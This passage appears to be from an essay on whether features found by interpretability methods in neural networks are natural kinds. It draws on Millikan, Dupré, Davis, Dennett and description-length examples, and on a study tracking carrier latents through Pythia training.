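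The available cases limit what anyone can learn about a feature. If every positive review in the data is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, researchers can't tell a feature for sentiment from one for subject. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Researchers can't try every input, so it would help to have an independent reason to expect a feature's properties to stay together on the inputs they haven't tried.

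### Kinds with a history

Biologists often have such a reason. They expect the next tiger to have a liver like the last one because tigers inherit their livers from common ancestors. On a popular view, this shared descent is also what makes something a tiger, so an animal exactly like a tiger that evolved independently on another planet would belong to a different species. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls categories like this historical kinds. Their members resemble one another because they were copied from each other or from the same originals. For example, two copies of a novel may share a misprint on page 40 because they came from the same original, though no law of nature requires it.

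Features can be copied from one neural network to another. Developers often train an existing model further for a special purpose, so the new model starts with all the old one's weights, and a coffee neuron in the new model can be a descendant of one in the old. Networks trained from separate seeds inherit no weights from each other. Their curve detectors are more like the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately for flight. These detectors may still have a common source in the training pictures, but each network forms its own from the curves in those pictures.

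Millikan's view therefore suggests narrower kinds than Slater's. If she is right about what holds a feature's properties together, discoveries about a neuron, including details that have no function, like the misprint, should carry over much more reliably to the model's descendants than to networks trained from new seeds.

Davide Serpico and Francesco Guala proposed in 2025 that kinds are developmental paths. This account can group things that look very different. A caterpillar and a butterfly share few visible properties, but caterpillars regularly turn into butterflies. Something similar might be true of a neuron that undergoes what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. The neuron would look like a jumble to anyone who saw only its final state. To define a kind, though, the path would have to recur, since everything has some history.

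Modular addition offers a simple candidate for what holds a feature's properties together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* divides training into three stages. The network memorises its training examples in the first stage and learns to handle new ones over the next two. A competition between reducing errors and keeping the weights small drives the process.

### Following latents through training

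In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring histories in two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate autoencoders on four layers at seven points in training, from before the first step to the final step, 143,000. They then matched latents between consecutive points by when they were active.

About 50 latents in each model, which the researchers call carriers, persisted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 carriers were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the model was still bad at predicting text. In the larger model, 29 of the 49 carriers were present by then.

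To find out whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. They compared this with removing a similar number of latents that were about as broad but had not persisted, and of narrow latents:

| Latents removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad latents that had not persisted | 0.57 | 0.14 |
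| Narrow latents | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The carriers mattered most in both models, though in the smaller one the uncertainty is large enough that they might not differ from the other broad latents. In the larger model, the narrow latents mattered more than the broad ones that hadn't persisted, so breadth alone doesn't explain the order.

In the smaller model, 32 of the carriers had reasonably clear meanings, such as words that open a sentence with a contrast. Removing all 32 raised the loss by only 0.001, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of those 19 respond to damaged characters, fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters, and similar text. A long history may pick out parts that the model depends on, but most of those parts would not appear in a catalogue of concepts.

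The carriers' properties also developed at different times. What activated each carrier was mostly settled by step 1,000, but the direction in which it contributed to the model's activations kept changing for most of training. When Stecher and colleagues gave the carriers in the finished smaller model their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the carriers altogether. So training fitted one half of the cluster to the half that had formed first. This counts against the idea that features appear as complete units, though it is compatible with development in several stages.

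Common latents also recur more often across autoencoder seeds, so some carriers may have seemed to persist because autoencoders find them easily, rather than because the network kept them. The comparison with other broad latents reduces this worry but does not remove it. Stecher and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from two models trained on the same text.

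### Selected together

Perhaps training binds parts into a unit by keeping or discarding them together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) explores this idea in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, treating circuits as "units of selection", somewhat as biologists treat genes or organisms.

The mathematics of training gives the idea some support. Take a neuron with one input weight u and one output weight v, so that its contribution to the output is

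y = v × ReLU(ux).

Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. When the neuron is active, a small change in u changes y by vx times that amount. If v is zero, changing u has no effect on y, so training to reduce the error does nothing to preserve u. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. If weights shrink by 1% per step and v stays at zero, about 37% of u will remain after 100 steps. Likewise, v has no effect on y when ux is zero, so weight decay shrinks v too.

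A neuron's input weights therefore persist only if its output weights make them useful. The finished modular addition network lacked this sort of mechanism, but researchers could test for it there by turning a neuron's output weights towards the wrong answers and then resuming training. If the output angle returned to twice the input angle, or the input angle moved to half the new output angle, training would be actively maintaining the relation between the two angles. If the neuron's weights instead shrank while other neurons replaced it, the process would be closer to natural selection.

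CarolusRenniusVitellius began with this Darwinian picture but came to think that it assumes the hardest part, identifying the circuit. Its predictions change a great deal depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. Saying that selection favoured a circuit requires already knowing which weights belong to it, and researchers have found that even tiny networks can contain many circuits that could each perform the task. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests working backwards, by looking for things that "live together, die together" and treating those as circuits.

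The fact that parts survive or disappear together can show that they are connected without showing how finely to divide them. In biology, hearts and lungs live and die together, yet they are two organs. Genes that do nothing useful can also spread because they sit next to a useful one on a chromosome. In a network, a wheel detector and the line detectors that feed it might depend on each other for survival, as might everything else the network needs to recognise cars.

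Training doesn't always favor the cat and car directions over their sum and difference. If a network's design lets researchers rotate the axes freely, they can redescribe the whole history of cat and car under plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, as a history of the sum and difference, with every step and every loss unchanged. Many popular training methods do treat the stored axes specially, because they adjust the step size for each weight separately, but those axes needn't be cat and car.

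This problem doesn't arise for neurons, because the ReLU fixes their axes. Researchers could hold one neuron at zero partway through training, continue training, and record which other neurons fade compared with an untouched copy of the run. Neurons that are just as active but do unrelated work should not fade. If the same groups faded together in run after run, that pattern would identify the groups without anyone having to decide beforehand which neurons belonged to them.

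## If no division is uniquely right, are all divisions equally good?

Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units. If networks have no single correct division either, researchers may seem free to divide them however they like. Philosophers have had the same argument about classifying animals, often using whales as an example.

### Is a whale a fish?

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) is a popular defence of conventionalism. Alexander imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that whales aren't fish, because their genes and tiny hairs show that they are mammals. Solomon replies that the Hebrew word *dag* means a finned creature that swims in the sea. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has the ships. Alexander argues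 that Solomon hasn't made a mistake, even though the time traveller knows more about whales, because whether whales are fish, unlike whether they have hair, isn't a question of fact.

He compares categories to national borders. The Germans who colonised Namibia obtained a long strip of land so they could sail down the Zambezi to the Indian Ocean, but Victoria Falls was in the way. The border was bad for their purpose, but a border can't be false. Similarly, a category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, because nobody is likely to have a use for it, but it wouldn't be incorrect.

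The philosopher John Dupré agrees with much of this. In *Are Whales Fish?*, he argues that scientists can't discover what a fish is. Sharks and salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to lampreys. The textbook definition of fish as cold-blooded also has exceptions, since some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water. Dupré thinks whales used to be fish and no longer are, simply because educated people stopped calling them fish.

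But Dupré also holds that everyday groupings may be "just as objectively real" as those of biologists. Biologists have no reason to group together all the plants that cooks call onions, yet there are presumably objective facts about those plants that make them good for flavouring stews. His position, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that there are many legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, and that real similarities support each of them.

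On this view, people decide whether the word "dog" includes wolves, but not whether a neuron in a network responds to wolves.

Promiscuous realists still disagree about whether some divisions are better than others. According to Onishi and Serpico, Dupré allows naturalness to come in degrees, while Anjan Chakravartty holds that all classifications based on real properties are equally objective. Onishi and Serpico think this view misses something. Their example is Echizen and Matsuba crabs, which differ greatly in taste and price in Japan but belong to the same species. The names depend only on where fishermen landed the crabs. People who say the difference isn't real mean that it matters only for cooking and the trade around it, though they accept that the crabs came ashore in different places. Similarly, a category counts as one of Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks only if it serves many different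 aims.

### Where does a mechanism end?

Boyd hoped that mechanisms could show which groups are kinds without appeal to people's interests. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Carl Craver argues that mechanisms can't do this, partly because people have to decide where a mechanism ends and when two mechanisms count as the same, as they did with the curve detectors.

Grouping cases by their causes can also give different results from grouping them by their effects. People can acquire HIV in several ways and develop the same illness, while late-stage syphilis can take very different forms. Someone trying to prevent disease may classify cases by how people became infected, while someone treating it may classify them by what is happening in the body. Similarly, one researcher might group neurons by how training produced them and another by what they do in the finished network.

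Craver points out that any detectable difference in a mechanism has some effect on what it does, and that whether the effect is too small to matter depends on what people care about. This is a problem for the obvious reply that a mechanism includes whatever makes a difference to the result.

Onishi and Serpico examined whether newer versions of the cluster theory avoid this problem. Khalidi's version identifies kinds with highly connected nodes in a causal diagram. Suppose a wheel neuron activates when a curve neuron and either a spoke neuron or a tyre neuron are active. A diagram of this could have a single node for "curve, with spoke or tyre", or separate nodes for "curve with spoke" and "curve with tyre". Both diagrams are accurate, but they have different numbers of nodes and arrows, so the number of kinds depends partly on how someone draws the diagram.

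Slater's version leaves out causes, and Onishi and Serpico object that it therefore explains too little. Biologists who found tiny gears on the legs of a young planthopper, a jumping insect, could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have them too, because such an intricate structure must have some cause that the insects share. Knowing that the insects' other properties form a stable cluster doesn't show that a newly discovered property belongs to it.

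They also consider Benjamin Jantzen's theory, which groups systems by the changes that make no difference to them. This might avoid some of the trouble with diagrams. But people react differently to thousands of substances, so unless someone decides which reactions matter, every person could be a separate kind.

Onishi and Serpico conclude that interests will always play some part in identifying natural kinds. They don't infer from this that the kinds are unreal, because people choose their purposes but not which classifications suit those purposes.

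### Choosing the question but not the answer

The blogger Zack Davis illustrates this with an example in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 8 and you have to guess it. You can learn either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is above 4. Either fact rules out half the possibilities, so each gives you one bit of information. But if you want your guess to be close, the second is more useful. The average squared error of the best guess is 5.25 if you know nothing, 5 if you know whether the number is odd or even, and 1.25 if you know whether it is above 4.

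Now suppose the number is how many people have come to a dance, and you want to know whether everyone can have a partner. Knowing whether the number is odd or even settles this, while knowing whether it is above 4 doesn't help. Once you have chosen what you want to know, which division helps you find out isn't up to you.

In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis had already replied to Alexander's argument. He accepts that ancient sailors had a good reason to use one word for salmon and dolphins. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But someone who predicts that they lay eggs, because 97% of known fish species do, will be wrong. Dolphins resemble fish in some properties and mammals in others, so both groupings can be useful. According to Davis, a boundary is wrong if it captures no "statistical structure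 in reality".

People can't avoid bad predictions by redefining a word. Suppose that things of one sort measure about (1, 2, 3) on three scales, and things of another sort about (2, 4, 6). If someone puts both in one category but still expects the other measurements to be 4 and 6 whenever the first is 2, they are still using the old categories. If they used only the new category, they would predict its averages, 3 and 4.5. Similarly, a researcher who labels a latent "animals" but never expects it to respond to birds is using a narrower category than the label suggests.

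Alexander and Davis disagree less than it seems. Both accept that some categories are useless and that there can be more than one good one. Even Solomon's category helps him predict whether hunters will need a boat or a horse. They disagree about which purposes should count. Davis contrasts leaving every mountain off a political map with leaving Everest off a map of mountains because your sister died climbing it. A company that studies only the features relevant to medical advice is like the first mapmaker, but it would be like the second if it relabelled a deception latent "storytelling" to avoid alarming customers. Davis's stricter standard is better for describing what a network does, because a label chosen to reassure people may no longer help anyone predict the network's behavior.

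Some divisions are also worse than others for several purposes at once. Davis imagines a factory that sorts objects by colour, shape and metal content. Knowing an object's natural category reduces the average squared error from 13.63 to 1.38, while knowing its category in a deliberately contorted scheme reduces it only to 4.12. The natural categories still do better if nobody cares about colour, reducing the error from 6.94 to 0.69, compared with 1.81 for the contorted ones.

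### Real patterns

Prediction error can't be the only test, because a scheme with a separate category for every object would make no errors. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test that also depends on how complicated a description is.

Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which form five black squares with some random dots out of place. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to send the rule, "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. He counts a pattern as real if some such description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever thinks of it. Creatures with different senses might therefore notice real patterns that people miss.

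Giving the picture a short name, such as "F", doesn't count. A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and some of those names would be 900 bits long. So a fair comparison has to include the vocabulary as well as the message.

The result can depend on how efficiently someone encodes the exceptions. Giving the position of one dot takes about 10 bits, so if 225 of the 900 dots are wrong, listing them one by one takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the original picture. But a more efficient code can give their positions in about 730 bits, so the squares are still a real pattern.

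More than one pattern can pass the test. Dennett imagines that Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next, and Jones may earn as much as Brown because his rule is quicker to use. Dennett holds that two such patterns can be equally real even when they lead to different predictions, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

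### Sixteen pictures

Statisticians use a similar test, called minimum description length, to choose between models, and *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* traces its connection with Dennett's idea. It is easy to apply to a small table of activations. Suppose that a layer has eight neurons, each either active or inactive, and that researchers record them on sixteen pictures:

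| Subject | Number of pictures | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Greyhound | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Terrier | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Taxi | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Van | 4 | 5, 6, 7 |

Listing every activation takes 16 × 8 = 128 bits. The alternative is to send a dictionary of typical patterns, then say which pattern each picture resembles and correct any errors. The lengths are as follows:

- Each pattern in the dictionary takes 8 bits, one for each neuron.
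- Choosing a pattern for a picture takes 1 bit if there are two patterns and 2 bits if there are four.
- Each correction takes 4 bits, one to announce it and three to say which of the eight neurons is wrong.
- One more bit marks the end of each picture's corrections.

| Division | Dictionary | Choosing patterns | Corrections and end marks | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (list every activation) | – | – | – | 128 |
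| Dogs; vehicles | 16 | 16 | 48 | 80 |
| Greyhounds; terriers; taxis; vans | 32 | 32 | 16 | 80 |
| Greyhounds and vans; terriers and taxis | 16 | 16 | 240 | 272 |

The broad division uses the greyhound and taxi patterns, so each terrier and van needs one correction. The narrow division needs no corrections but has a dictionary twice as large, so both come to 80 bits. Combining greyhounds with vans is much worse, because half the pictures then need seven corrections each.

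Of the 32,767 ways to sort sixteen pictures into two groups, only 29 give a shorter description than the plain list. Separating dogs from vehicles gives the shortest, by 20 bits. The other 28 each differ from that division by only one or two pictures.

The tie between broad and narrow groups depends on the amount of data. With eight pictures in the same proportions, the broad division gives the shorter description, at 48 bits compared with 56. With 160 pictures, the narrow division gives the shorter one, at 512 bits compared with 656, because a larger dictionary is worthwhile if researchers use it often enough. But dividing the greyhounds into two groups at random would make the description longer and save no corrections, however many pictures there were.

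The researchers' purpose matters too. If they don't care about neurons 4 and 8, they can leave out all the corrections, and the broad division then needs 32 bits while the narrow one needs 64. This doesn't help the mixture of greyhounds and vans, which without corrections gets half of the activations of the other six neurons wrong, no better than tossing a coin. The mixture could still be a good category for some purpose that depends on facts these neurons don't record.

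The same test partly explains what is wrong with cat+car. Suppose cats and cars each appear in half of all pictures, independently. Recording both takes 2 bits per picture. Their sum is 0 in a quarter of pictures, 1 in half and 2 in the rest, so the best code for it takes 1.5 bits on average. The difference also takes 1.5 bits, making 3 in total. But someone who already knows the sum can use a shorter code for the difference, which brings the total back to 2 bits, because a sum of 0 or 2 means the difference must be 0. So the sum and difference are worse only if each feature has to make sense without the other. That requirement is reasonable, but it is still one that people bring to the comparison.

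Goodman would object that the length of a description depends on the language, and that a language built around "grue" would make "green" look complicated. This is true, but switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. That difference could easily reverse the results for sixteen pictures, but it matters much less for millions.

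### What should researchers report?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the search for a single true decomposition. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as one step in a larger process, or explain it through the opening and closing of channels in the cell, and neither level is uniquely right. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. On this view, feature splitting is not a failure, because different dictionaries may suit different purposes.

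Different purposes can justify dictionaries of different sizes, but they can't explain why dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose's two autoencoders had the same purpose and size, yet shared fewer than half of their latents. If two such dictionaries do equally well on every test, researchers should say that the choice between them is arbitrary.

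How a researcher should describe a dog feature depends on which of these positions is right. Someone who believes in a single correct division can report that the network has a dog feature, but needs evidence that no other division does as well. A conventionalist can say only that the label "dog" has been useful to certain people for a certain task. A promiscuous realist would state the purpose and the level of detail. In the example above, one dog feature is enough to predict neurons 1 to 3, but predicting neuron 4 requires separate features for greyhounds and terriers. Dennett's account suggests adding the error rate and the alternatives that did worse. Such reports would be useful even to people who reject promiscuous realism, because if the same division did best for every purpose, that would be evidence for a single correct one.

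Ludwig (2023), in *From naturalness to materiality*, would go further and stop asking which features are natural kinds. He argues that philosophers have identified several ways for a category to be more than arbitrary, and that arguing over which one deserves the word "natural" achieves little. If a category is a stable cluster in Slater's sense but too specialised to be a bottleneck in Franklin-Hall's sense, we can say so. Interpretability researchers could easily adopt this habit, since most of their experiments test only one or two of these conditions.

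### Varieties of structuralism

Some philosophers think that science discovers relations between things more reliably than it discovers the things themselves. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, uses this tradition, known as structuralism, to sort researchers' views of neural network representations into four groups:

- Structural realists think that structures exist in nature and that scientists discover them.
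- Structural idealists think that people impose structures in order to organise their experience and make predictions.
- Eliminative structuralists think that only structures exist, and that neurons or features are nothing more than positions in them.
- Non-eliminative structuralists think that structures are abstract mathematical objects, and that the things in them exist but get their identity from their positions.

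Culcu classifies papers using up to three questions. The first is whether a paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right. The second is whether it treats structure as something researchers discover or something they impose. If it treats structure as discovered, the third is whether it takes that structure to be a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as realist.

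Culcu concludes that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic outlook, but five papers that one person chose and classified can't show this. Williams and colleagues found the opposite attitude in interpretability, where researchers write about "true" features and carving networks at their joints. The question of whether researchers discover or impose structure also leaves out a common case. In the example with sixteen pictures, the researchers choose the code and the purpose, but the activations determine which division gives the shortest description.

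Structural realism offers a new way to think about cat and cat+car. If two networks have the same distances between pictures but different axes, a structural realist could say that the distances are real and that there is no fact about which axes are correct. This is plausible for a word embedding, but much less so for a layer of neurons, where the ReLU makes the axes part of the structure too.
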